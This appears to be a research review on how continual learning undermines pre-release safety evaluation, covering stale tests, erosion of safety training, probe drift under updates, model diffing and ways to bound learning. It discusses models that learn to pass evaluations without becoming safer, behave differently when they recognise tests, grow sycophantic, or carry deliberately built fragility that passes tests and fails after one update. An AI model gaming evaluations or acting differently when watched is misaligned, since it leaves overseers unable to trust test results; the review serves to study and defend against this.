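Stephanie Chan gave an early version of this argument in a 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*. Her main concern is that current evaluations and much safety training assume a single unchanging model and cost too much to repeat continually. In slides from February 2026, she adds that how serious the problem is depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would create 720,000 new versions a day.

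Barez focuses on the freezing of the weights, a step that is easy to overlook. Testers report on a model M, but if it keeps learning, the public soon has M′, then M″. Barez says that such an evaluation has a half-life. If each update had a 1% chance of making a test result false, the chance that the result was still true would fall to one half after 69 updates. A developer who updates every five hours would reach that point in two weeks, and one who updates every three months would reach it in 17 years. Barez gives no estimate of the real rate, which is unlikely to be the same for both developers, since a quarterly release usually changes much more.

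Pacchiardi and colleagues separate two assumptions behind ordinary testing: that a model behaves the same way over time, and that it behaves the same way for every user. Updating a shared model after release violates only the first assumption, but updating separate weights for each user violates both.

In a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, which begins with *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the argument depends more on the agent's design, chiefly on whether its updates are limited and readable. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel expects the moment between training and release to lose its meaning, and would replace a single check at that moment with monthly or quarterly inspections. If an agent updated every five hours, a monthly inspection would examine about one version in 146.

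### Safety training is no longer the last change

Safety training comes late in development, and if the developer then freezes the weights, no later training can weaken the model's refusals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the LessWrong series, calls this the last-mover advantage and builds on Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*. If an agent keeps learning, its work changes the weights after safety training. Barez points out that the weights responsible for safety are not separate from those responsible for ability, so learning about a new software library could alter both.

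Continued learning also weakens data filtering, in which developers remove dangerous material from the text a model trains on. A frozen model can still read such material while working, but it can combine only a limited amount in one context, whereas a learning agent could absorb it over months. An attacker could also supply the material one document at a time, so the developer couldn't screen it all at once, as a company can with a customer's fine-tuning dataset. Filtering would keep some of its value. In *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small survey of AI safety researchers from the same series, two respondents noted that filtering helps to shape a model's early concepts. Another said that filtering already matters less for agents that can search the web.

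Developers could regain the advantage by adding a round of safety training after every update. Chan objects that reinforcement learning for alignment is too large and expensive to repeat. But Cursor already repeats reinforcement learning on Composer several times a day, so short rounds are affordable for one shared model. Her objection is stronger when developers would have to retrain thousands of personal copies.

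A short round of safety training might also fail to restore what changed on the job. Knoche argues that safety training relies on a model's existing concepts, which learning can shift. For instance, an agent might still refuse to help with deception but have learned to classify a deceptive request as marketing.

### Testing every update

The best reply to the argument is that developers can collect experience, update a copy of the agent, test it, and release it only if it passes. The agent in use then always runs on tested weights. Cursor follows this procedure with Composer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends adding past failures to the tests, trying each new version on limited traffic, and returning automatically to the old one if results get worse.

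With this reply, premise 2 is not a problem between releases, but only for tests that fit into the update cycle. A developer can run an automated benchmark within five hours. Experts who spend weeks looking for ways to misuse a model would report on a version the public no longer uses. Cursor's autocomplete leaves even less time, since releasing a version and collecting data for the next step takes only 1.5 to 2 hours. Delaying each release would also slow learning, because Cursor's method needs data from the current version.

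Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, calculated how much testing each update needs. They compared old and new versions of a simulated robot on the same tasks and wanted confidence that success on earlier tasks had not fallen by more than five percentage points. With one common statistical rule, each of three comparisons needed 4,229 paired trials, even if the two versions never differed. A rule that counts only the trials in which the versions differ needed 117. If the new version failed at 5% of the tasks that the old one could do, the chance of seeing no such failure in 117 trials would be

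0.95¹¹⁷ ≈ 0.0025

The same formula gives about 6,000 trials for a fall of a tenth of a percentage point. Even a fall that small could matter if the failure were serious.

In the simulation, with 2,000 runs available to check each update, the common rule accepted none of 256 updates, so its safety record was perfect only because the robot had stopped learning. The better rule accepted 81. When the accepted updates also shaped later learning, the robot with the better rule finished with a success rate of 60%, compared with 31% for a frozen robot. A robot that replayed old examples and had no such check reached 100% without forgetting anything. These results show that a strict check can prevent much of the benefit of learning. They don't show that developers can do without checks, because the simulation was deliberately simple.

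Developers also have to choose what to compare each update with. If every version may be half a percentage point worse than the one before, 140 updates in a month could lower a score by 70 points. Comparing each version with the released one prevents this, but Ma and Wu point out that it can miss the loss of gains made after release. A success rate that rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26% is still within five points of where it began. They therefore make a new version the standard for a task whenever the test shows that it is at least as good at that task as the old standard.

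Barez and Chan both warn that an agent that learns from its evaluations may learn to pass them without becoming safer. A developer can prevent the agent from learning directly from the tests by testing only snapshots. But discarding every version that fails still selects for versions that pass, much as population-based training selected for cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

A company could avoid the time pressure by letting an agent keep learning in-house and releasing snapshots only as fast as it can test them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as a plausible outcome. The public would have an ordinary frozen model, while the company's staff would work with an agent that had changed since its last full test.

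### Small updates

The earlier fine-tuning results show that small changes can add up, so premise 3 may still be a concern even if each update is small. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test based only on a model's answers, however extensive, can guarantee that the model will remain aligned after even one update. This is because two sets of weights can produce identical answers and still react differently to training.

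A network with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Its output for an input x is abx. One copy has a = 1 and b = 1, and another has a = 10 and b = 0.1. Both return x for every input, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Each copy then takes one step of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.1, on a single example with input 1 and target output 2.

| | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
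|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 1 and 1 | x | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21x |
| Second copy | 10 and 0.1 | x | 10.01 and 1.1 | 11.01x |

Bakman and colleagues also built language models that passed standard safety tests but failed badly after one update on harmless data. Ordinary models did not fail this way. A Llama model with 3 billion weights gave safe answers to 97.5% of AdvBench requests before such an update and 97.3% after it. The researchers do not claim that extreme fragility is common in normal training. Their proof shows that passing a test cannot guarantee safety after an update, not that failure is likely. It applies only to testers who cannot see or change the weights, because a developer can carry out the update and test the result.

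A continual learning method that prevents forgetting may not preserve an agent's safety training. In one of Barez's scenarios, some users object to CodeBot's refusals and explain that they are security professionals. Most of them are telling the truth, and they are pleased when CodeBot gives in, so it learns to give in more often without forgetting anything. Chan partly accepts the more optimistic view that losing safety training is a form of forgetting, which a good method would prevent, provided that researchers solve continual learning "in the right ways".

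### Variants, notes and filters

Pacchiardi and colleagues note that testers already examine fine-tuned copies and copies without safety training, as well as the exact model that the public will use. For some risks, this is a strong answer to premise 4. If a copy that refuses nothing still cannot help with a biological weapon, losing refusals later cannot by itself create that danger. However, a learning agent may also gain abilities. In another of Barez's scenarios, CodeBot becomes better at exploiting software because security researchers discuss their legitimate work with it.

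Months of experience are harder to imitate. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says that testers could write a stored memory as large as a real one, but probably couldn't recreate its chains of cause and effect. For example, an assistant might change a file in March, see a colleague work around the change in April and draw a lesson from the conflict in May. The testers' version only has to be similar enough to lead to similar behaviour, but it is hard to know how similar that is, because learning agents may be sensitive to small differences in experience and may have multiple attractors. Premise 4 is therefore more convincing for personal weights than for a shared model, whose users as a group will probably be similar from one month to the next.

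Premise 5 describes the current state of research, so new methods could make it false. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) looks for regions of weights within which a model is guaranteed to keep chosen properties. A region containing only the released weights always qualifies, but it leaves no room to learn. To be useful, a region has to be large enough for the model to learn what customers want, but still exclude the changes that testers fear.

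An agent with frozen weights can also change after release if it has a memory, so the same argument applies to its notes. Shao and colleagues' frozen agent, for example, refused far fewer harmful requests after it could read summaries of its own work. Developers can at least inspect and test a note before the agent uses it. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes such a check for changes to named parts of a prompt, with the weights fixed. For changes to the weights, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends being able to return to an earlier version, among other precautions, but going back also discards everything useful the agent has learned since.

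Output filters can block a harmful answer regardless of how the agent came to produce it. Among the methods that might still work, Chan lists classifiers that run during use and probes that take little compute to read a model's activations. She adds that researchers have not yet applied them to continual learning and that they are probably insufficient alone. Probes are at greater risk of failing than text filters, because the same activation may come to mean something else as the weights change. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect filters to remain useful for plainly harmful text, such as toxic language, but to miss new abilities and tendencies or detect them too late. Even a perfect filter would not make the old evaluation accurate, though it would make some of the evaluation's errors less dangerous.

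### Is a frozen model safer?

These objections all treat the frozen model as the safe standard, but Behdin and colleagues call fixed policies "not a viably safer alternative". They give four reasons why the world comes to differ from the one a model was trained on: the agent's own actions change its surroundings, the surroundings change for other reasons, people revise the agent's goals, and new situations arise. For example, a frozen coding assistant might keep recommending a software library after someone discovers a serious flaw in it. The advice would no longer be safe, even though the assistant's weights and answers would be exactly those that testers approved.

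In a simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed controller failed as friction increased, while one that kept learning continued to work. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that learned from live results how to match drivers with passengers, which let drivers complete millions more rides a year. Lyft's researchers said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and before the global launch they alternated between policies in live use to measure the effects.

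Learning could also speed up safety repairs. When an agent misbehaves in an unfamiliar situation, developers could retrain it promptly instead of adding another instruction to its prompt, according to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*. Behdin and colleagues suggest that an agent might adapt to new safety rules without training from scratch. But a method that teaches skills well may not teach alignment as well.

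The case for continual learning is strong where the reward measures what people care about, as completed rides largely do for Lyft. Behdin and colleagues limit their position to agents with a trustworthy reward signal. Safety often has no such signal, because a user who asked for malware is unlikely to reward a refusal. Their argument also shows only that models need to change, and developers can change them by releasing tested new versions. They recommend constant checks and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. Their argument gives developers a reason to let agents learn, but it doesn't justify relying on a test done before the agent learned.

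### What the argument means for each form of weight change

In January 2026, Barez wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was still "pretty far" off by the standards of AI. *Perspectives on continual learning* reports that five of seven survey respondents put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years below 50%. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* adds that most of the problems it considers would be much smaller if agents learned without changing their weights. But Barez was describing models that learn while they serve users, and Cursor's frequent updates show that a company can make test results go out of date sooner without building such a model.

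| Form of weight change | Effect of the argument on pre-release testing |
|---|---|
| A new version every few months | Leaves it alone, because testers can examine each version before the public uses it |
| One shared model, updated every few hours | Weakens it, because automated tests can keep up but long expert tests cannot |
| Separate weights that keep learning for each user or company | Defeats it as sufficient evidence, because the copies diverge and testing every update of each one is impractical |
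| Layers that learn during a single input | Mostly leaves it alone if the weights reset, because testers can supply long inputs, but defeats it if the changes accumulate |

Adapters do not change the conclusion about personal weights, although removing the adapter restores the model that testers examined. Of the forms that the argument weakens or defeats, only the shared model is in wide commercial use. For now, tests that need experts and several weeks are most at risk.

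## Testing and monitoring agents as they learn

Developers who can't repeat every test after every update can still study how copies of an agent develop before release, then watch the released agents for signs of the same changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this trajectory-centred evaluation. It aims to find out how an agent's behaviour can change and how to recognise early that it is changing in those ways.

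### Simulated use before release

For the coding assistant, the procedure might look like this (the numbers are invented):

1. Put 300 copies of the agent in a sandbox, a simulated workplace with projects, tools and programmers. Each copy needs the full joint state, including the learning rule's own variables.
2. Let each copy work and learn for 900 updates, on different jobs.
3. After every 50 updates, take a snapshot of each copy and test it with learning switched off. Measure both what it can do and what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses harmful requests.
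4. Discard the snapshot and let the copy it came from continue learning.
5. Train a second model, called a predictive monitor, on the records. From an agent's current state and its upcoming work, the monitor predicts a later test result.
6. After release, run the monitor on the agents in use and retest those for which it forecasts trouble.

Each copy goes through 18 tests, so the developer gets 5,400 results. Evaluators can write all the jobs in advance, which makes it easy to compare conditions, or they can simulate programmers who react to what the assistant does. They can also let the agent choose its own next step. Whatever the design, the simulation has to be separate from real systems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, warns that an agent in training will explore actions nobody anticipated, which could include pressing a real delete button thousands of times.

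Pacchiardi and colleagues treat monitoring as an ordinary prediction problem, so the monitor doesn't have to explain how the weights produce behaviour. They want its forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the agents it gives a 20% chance of becoming unsafe do become unsafe. The monitor should also indicate when an agent is becoming harder to predict.

Most of this is still a proposal. Shao and colleagues ran the closest experiments, testing a self-training model every ten updates and a simulated customer service agent every ten rounds. The service agent ran for 100 rounds with fixed weights, and each test had only ten questions. An agent that behaves unsafely 10% of the time would pass such a test about 35% of the time. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes research on changes to models themselves as less mature than research on the other ways agents store what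 they learn.

Scale is another obstacle, because each update of Composer uses billions of tokens from real users, and simulating that much work for hundreds of copies would be very expensive. Even a large sandbox test could not rule out chaos or an attractor that no copy happened to reach.

### Forecasting later behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues give one example of a working forecast, for a model that learns only in its context window. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues put up to 128 answered questions in the context of Llama-3.1-8B, with every answer fitting a particular personality, such as a psychopathic one. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in keeping with that personality.

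They treat each example as evidence for the personality, with later examples adding less than earlier ones. If p is the probability of an answer that fits the personality and N is the number of examples, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's initial inclination, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α determines how quickly further examples lose their effect. With the invented values b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula gives:

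| Examples in the context | Probability of an answer that fits the personality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 12% |
| 36 | 50% |
| 64 | 88% |
| 100 | 98% |

The personality becomes the more likely one when the right side of the formula reaches zero, which happens here at 36 examples. A monitor with good estimates of the three constants could therefore forecast the change while the model still behaves well almost all the time.

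Bigelow and colleagues also pushed the model towards or away from the personality by adding a fixed vector to its activations. In the formula, this adds a constant to the right side. They fitted the formula at some strengths of the push and used it to predict behaviour at the others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, and between predicted and observed turning points it was 0.97.

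The accuracy is impressive, but the problem was simple. All the examples pointed the same way, and there were only two kinds of answer. The formula also fits average behaviour better than individual responses, and the researchers fitted its constants separately for each personality, using data from the same model. A monitor for an assistant's notes would have to handle mixed evidence, and a monitor for changing weights would need a different formula.

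For weights, the closest result is a forecast from one subject to another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then measured the same behaviour on other subjects. They converted each rate to a position on the bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. After this conversion, the two rates lay close to a straight line:

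position on the new subject ≈ α + β × position on the training subject

With the invented values α = −1 and β = 0.6, unsafe rates of 20%, 50% and 80% on medical questions would predict rates of about 7%, 16% and 31% on home repair. Longer training mostly moved a model along the same line. A developer could therefore test an agent often on the subject of its work and estimate how far a bad habit has spread to other subjects.

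When Mukherjee and colleagues tested their fitted line on a model they had left out of the fit, it typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% of the variation in unsafe answers. The line doesn't predict when an agent will reach a given point, and it can change if learning is restricted to certain layers. The training data also contained overt examples of the bad behaviour, so the study doesn't show whether refusals that weaken during harmless work follow a similar pattern.

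### How often to retest

Without a reliable forecast, a developer can work out when the next test is due from a limit on how much one update can do. Suppose an agent gives harmful answers to 1% of a set of test requests at release, and the developer will accept at most 3%. The margin is 0.02. If one update can raise the rate by at most 0.00005, the number of updates that could use up the margin is

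0.02 / 0.00005 = 400

The developer therefore has to retest within 400 updates. That is about 12 weeks at one update every five hours, but less than seven hours at one update a minute. If the retest finds a rate of 2%, half the margin is gone, and the developer has to test again within 200 updates.

The measured rate is also uncertain. With 1,000 test requests and a true rate of 1%, the typical sampling error is 0.3 percentage points. Setting aside twice that amount leaves a margin of about 1.4 percentage points, which shortens the first interval to 280 updates.

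The limit of 0.00005, or one extra harmful answer in 20,000, is hard to establish. To detect a rise that small from a single update, testers would need a separate random sample of about 32 million requests for each version, before and after. They could measure the rise over hundreds of updates and divide by the number of updates, but that gives an average, and a safe interval depends on the largest rise. The largest rise may also come from a kind of work the agent has not done yet. Bakman and colleagues proved that no test of a model's answers can guarantee what the next update will do.

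Published results suggest that the limit could be much higher. In Liu and colleagues' self-training experiments, the refusal rate fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 updates, an average of 0.00075 to 0.001 per update. At that rate, a margin of 0.02 would be used up in 20 to 27 updates. The decline then levelled off, so a testing interval based on the early updates would have been needlessly short later.

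Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests retesting an agent whenever it has moved too far from its evaluated state, instead of after a fixed number of updates. A developer could measure this distance with little compute by comparing the agent's output probabilities with those of the released version on a fixed set of texts. This would detect an unusually large update immediately. However, an agent can stop refusing requests it used to refuse even when the average distance is small, because a slight change in the first few words of an answer can decide whether it refuses.

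Giving each user separate weights multiplies the number of tests needed. In Chan's scenario of 500 companies whose models update every minute, testing every 400 updates would mean 1,800 tests a day. In another of her scenarios, half of the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning. If those roughly 3 billion assistants updated once a day, testing at the same interval would require about 7.5 million tests a day. Developers could instead test a random sample to estimate how common a problem is, but this would not identify most of the agents that have it. Predictive monitors would be most valuable here, because developers could use them to direct a limited number of tests to the agents most likely to need them.

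### How tests affect what they measure

Turning learning off during tests keeps an agent from learning the signs of a test. Barez suggests these signs could include formal questions and systematic probing. Some layers learn during a single input, and blocking all changes to them would remove the model's short-term memory, so testers have to let these layers change and then restore the old weights after each test.

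This precaution does not stop an agent from learning about tests in other ways, such as reading about them while it works. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Deckenbach and colleagues found that knowledge about evaluations gained in training may make models act more safely even if they never mention being tested. Searching an agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests would miss this effect. Awareness of being tested has already affected the evaluation of an ordinary frontier model. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess the model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

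Switching learning off also removes the process that testers want to study. To see how an agent will respond to further learning, they can give copies a standard amount of extra training and test them again. This method revealed a difference between Lu, Tang and Cavallaro's two models, which had similar refusal scores. A developer could include such a test at every interval in the sandbox, though this would require extra training runs.

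### Whether probes remain valid

Behavioural tests are slow, so developers also use probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations while it runs. A typical probe multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold. A developer trains it on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. If the agent's weights later change, the probe can misclassify the same requests.

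Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four purposes on two models, then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. Some updates were fine-tuning, and others were quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also test old probes on models after further training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) moved probes from four base models to chat and reasoning models built from them.

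| Study | Change to the model | What happened to the old probes |
|---|---|---|
| Duan | Quantization | AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 1–3% of cases |
| Duan | Fine-tuning | AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 43–54% of cases |
| *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* | Small updates on refusals, 3-billion-weight model | AUC fell by about 0.08 to 0.10 |
| *Train the Model, Not the Reader* | 1,500 further training steps | Accuracy fell almost to chance |
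| Tsatsos | Training into a chat or reasoning model | AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test |

Tsatsos's result is surprising because the direction in the activations that separates safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But a probe responds to movement along only one direction, and much of a rotation can therefore leave its scores unchanged. Duan and Tsatsos also read different activations, which may partly explain why their results disagree. Duan used the last token of each request at six fixed layers, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens and chose the layer that worked best on the training examples. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship transferred well when they read activations within the text. But at the last position, where the answer forms, even newly trained probes found less information after the models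 were trained further, in four of six model families.

The type of training probably matters too. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning had barely changed the activations of the available models. That is encouraging for agents that learn the way Composer does, but none of those models had spent months learning from live users.

In Duan's experiments, new probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. The information was still there, but its direction in the activations had shifted slightly, so Duan could repair the old probes without new labels. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models, found a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, and applied the old probe to the converted activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan could also predict, before testing an updated model,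 which probes were most likely to fail, so a developer could check those first.

An update can make an alarm unreliable without changing its AUC, because AUC ignores the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve and the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so that 1% cause a false alarm. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking of requests and the AUC stay the same, but 15% of harmless requests now cause a false alarm.

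Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a case almost this bad among publicly released model updates, with the false-alarm rate rising from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by at least half in one. Duan's method of realigning activations often failed to bring the rate back to its target. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless requests brought it back in all nine comparisons in their first set.

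This check takes little enough compute to run after every update of a shared model. However, it restores only the rate of false alarms. A developer needs labelled harmful examples to measure how many harmful requests the probe still catches, and old examples may not resemble what the agent has since learned to do.

Developers should also be cautious about training on a monitoring probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

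### Comparing the model before and after

A probe tests for one known property, but learning may change something nobody thought to monitor. Researchers can look for such changes with model diffing, which compares the activations of two models. One common tool, the crosscoder, learns a single dictionary of features for both models and estimates how strongly each model uses each feature. Features are recurring patterns in activations that often correspond to recognizable concepts. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), comparing models before and after fine-tuning has helped reveal the mechanisms behind emergent misalignment.

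Barez hopes to use similar methods to check whether the features behind refusal survive each batch of updates. A safety mechanism could weaken before behaviour changes, so this might give earlier warning than a behavioural test. Some features do last. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for personality traits taken from early in pretraining could still influence the finished model's behaviour. But Barez acknowledges that mature tools for following features through learning don't exist yet.

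Existing tools for comparing models miss some real differences and flag some false ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders are not sensitive enough to find the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. These are probably the changes most similar to those in a learning agent. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) points out that many features that crosscoders mark as belonging to one model occur in both.

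Such comparisons also take a lot of data. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) looks for side effects of fine-tuning by running both models on about 200 million tokens unrelated to the training. A company might be able to run this comparison every month for one shared model, but not for each of 100,000 personal copies. For now, model diffing is more useful for investigating a change that another test has found than for certifying that nothing has changed.

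### Tests without a correct answer

A learning agent's correct answers can change as its work changes. If a team switches from UTC to local time, a test that requires UTC will penalize the agent for learning the new rule. Metamorphic tests avoid this problem by checking whether the agent answers related inputs consistently. If it gives the answer y to an input x, it should also give y to f(x), where f changes only irrelevant details. Chan's example is that self-driving cars should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, which remains a valid test even if the laws change between 2025 and 2030.

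When testing a coding assistant, a tester might rename variables, reword a request, or attribute a wrong diagnosis to a stranger instead of the user. The advice should stay the same. If it starts to depend on who made the diagnosis, the assistant may be becoming sycophantic. The method can also help detect an agent that recognizes tests. The tester rewrites a formal test question as an ordinary work request and checks whether the agent still refuses.

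Language models can answer identical requests differently, so testers need a baseline to measure the effect of rewording. If answers to the same request disagree 4% of the time and answers to a reworded request disagree 10% of the time, the rewording accounts for about 6 percentage points. A rise in this difference from one snapshot of the agent to the next would be a reason to investigate.

Software can run such tests without labelled answers. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) applied 36 consistency rules to three language models on four benchmarks. The difficult part is ensuring that an alteration is irrelevant, since a small change of wording can change what a request means. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) therefore studies whether automatically checking meaning makes the tests more valid.

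Chan's caveats about classifiers and probes also apply to metamorphic tests, which researchers had not yet tried on learning agents as of February 2026. These tests also measure only consistency, so an agent that helps everyone write malware, however they phrase the request, would pass. Learning can also make an old rule wrong. If a company adopts different security standards for two programming languages, the assistant should start treating them differently, and somebody has to update the test.

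## Limiting how far learning can move an agent

Tests and monitors detect a change only after the learning rule has produced it. A developer can also choose a learning rule that keeps changes small. Any bound on harmful learning also restricts useful learning, so the developer has to decide how much useful learning to give up to limit the harmful kind.

### Contraction and its price

A learning rule is a contraction if every update brings two copies of an agent closer together, by at least a fixed ratio, whenever both get the same experience:

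distance after ≤ q × distance before, with q below 1

Suppose q is 0.99, and differences in experience add at most 0.01 to the distance at each update. Two copies that start out identical can then move apart, but never by more than 1, however long they run. At that distance, the 1% shrinkage cancels the 0.01 that experience can add.

Such a rule would remove both obstacles to prediction. The agent's Lyapunov exponent would be at most ln 0.99, or about −0.01, which rules out chaos. The agent would also have only one basin of attraction, because copies with the same experience would converge to the same trajectory wherever they started.

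The shrinkage applies to lessons too. If two copies have identical experience except that one receives an extra correction, the resulting distance between them halves every 69 updates, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. At one update every five hours, the correction loses half its effect in two weeks and about 94% in two months.

| q | Largest possible distance | Time for a lesson's effect to halve |
|---|---|---|
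| 0.9 | 0.1 | 7 updates |
| 0.99 | 1 | 69 updates |
| 0.999 | 10 | 693 updates |

Making an agent's memory last ten times as long also lets learning move the agent ten times as far. The developer can avoid this only by letting each experience change the agent less, so that the agent learns less from it. Repetition helps, because when q is 0.99, a lesson that recurs at every update builds up to 100 times the effect of a lesson that occurs once. A strongly contracting assistant could therefore keep the habits it practises daily, but it would forget how the team handles its yearly accounts.

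Contraction also doesn't make the copies safe. If every user rewards flattery, all the copies become flatterers together.

An anchor produces a contraction only if it pulls the copies together more strongly than learning pushes them apart. In the earlier example of one weight with low points at −1 and 1, an update with η = 0.1 multiplies small distances near 0 by 1.1. An anchor that removes 15% of the weight's distance from 0 at each update lowers this factor to 0.95. Every copy then converges to 0 and learns neither solution.

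### Seven practical limits

No known anchor makes a language model's learning a contraction without also preventing much of the learning. Developers therefore rely on weaker limits.

| Limit | When it acts | What it needs | Can it undo a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor to released weights or outputs | During an update | The released version | Yes, gradually |
| Projection away from safety directions | During an update | Examples of safe behaviour | No |
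| Selection of training examples | Before an update | Only the new examples | No |
| Fixed and changeable parts | During an update | A way to choose the fixed parts | Only by removing the changeable part |
| Repeated character training | After an update | Examples of the intended character | Partly |
| Gated updates | Before an update takes effect | A trustworthy monitor | No |
| Rollback | After a problem appears | Saved copies | Yes, along with everything learned since |

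An anchor to the weights can treat all of them alike or protect some more than others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the latter, by adding a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's earlier value, Fᵢ estimates how strongly earlier behaviour depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Bach and colleagues tried EWC while training models on four tasks in turn. On AdvBench, it lowered the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 17.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. On HarmBench, attacks on the LLaMA model succeeded slightly more often with EWC (31.0%) than without it (27.8%).

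An anchor to the outputs penalizes divergence from the released model's answers. In the same experiments, it changed the AdvBench rate by at most about three percentage points, and made it worse for one of the three models. This is probably because Bach and colleagues chose comparison methods that need no safety data. An anchor that compares answers only on mathematics questions does little to preserve how the model answers requests for malware.

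Guo and colleagues instead compare answers to safety-related requests, which added 1.3 points to their safety score on top of their other measures. *Adversarial Latent Embedding Repair for LLM Continual Learning* uses artificial inputs rather than a prepared list of requests. It searches for inputs on which the learner departs most from a frozen reference model, then trains the learner to match the reference on those inputs.

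The developer also has to choose which version to anchor to. Guo and colleagues compare the model with its state before it began learning the current subject, not with the released version, so small losses can add up from one subject to the next. A permanent anchor to the released version avoids this but can preserve outdated behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that regulations, cultural norms and newly discovered failures change what people want from a model.

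### Projection away from safety directions

Projection removes the part of an update that would move the weights in a direction on which safety depends. If V contains such directions, at right angles to one another and each of length 1, a gradient g becomes

g − V Vᵀ g

For example, if safety depends only on the first of two weights, the gradient (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

Guo and colleagues built SafeAnchor around this step. They use 500 examples of refusals and helpful answers to find the directions in which small changes most affect those responses. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the measured sensitivity. The method relaxes the projection in layers where safety is less concentrated, adds the output anchor, and recomputes the directions after each subject. If refusals on 200 separate requests fall below 95% of their original rate, it runs 200 steps of safety training.

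The SafeAnchor paper compares its method with seven other ways of training Llama-2-7B-Chat. SafeGrad, the best of the seven, removes the parts of gradients that conflict with safety training. The model's safety score at release was 91.4, and its task score was 38.2.

| Method | Safety after 1 subject | After 3 | After 5 | Task score after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.3 | 43.6 | 24.9 | 62.7 |
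| 10% safety examples mixed in | 82.5 | 64.8 | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 84.1 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 89.8 | 85.2 | 81.6 | 61.4 |

Most of the gain came from projection. A strict version alone raised the safety score after three subjects from 43.6 to 79.6, but lowered task performance by 4.4 points. The relaxed version did better on both safety and the tasks. Results for Mistral-7B-Instruct were similar, with a final safety score of 82.6, compared with 39.2 for ordinary fine-tuning.

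The gains last through five subjects, but the decline continues at about two points per subject. If it stayed linear, SafeAnchor would fall to 43.6 after about 24 subjects, or 23,000 updates. Ordinary fine-tuning reaches that level after three subjects. Those 23,000 updates would take 13 years at one every five hours, but 16 days at one a minute. The five-subject results also need replication, because the task scores listed after the first, second and third subjects are identical to the decimal, and separate measurements would be very unlikely to match that closely.

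A more basic objection is that safety may not have directions of its own. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. Updates along these directions improved a model's mathematics when it was trained on mathematics and made it more harmful when it was trained on harmful examples. The researchers then trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Removing these directions from the update reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together.

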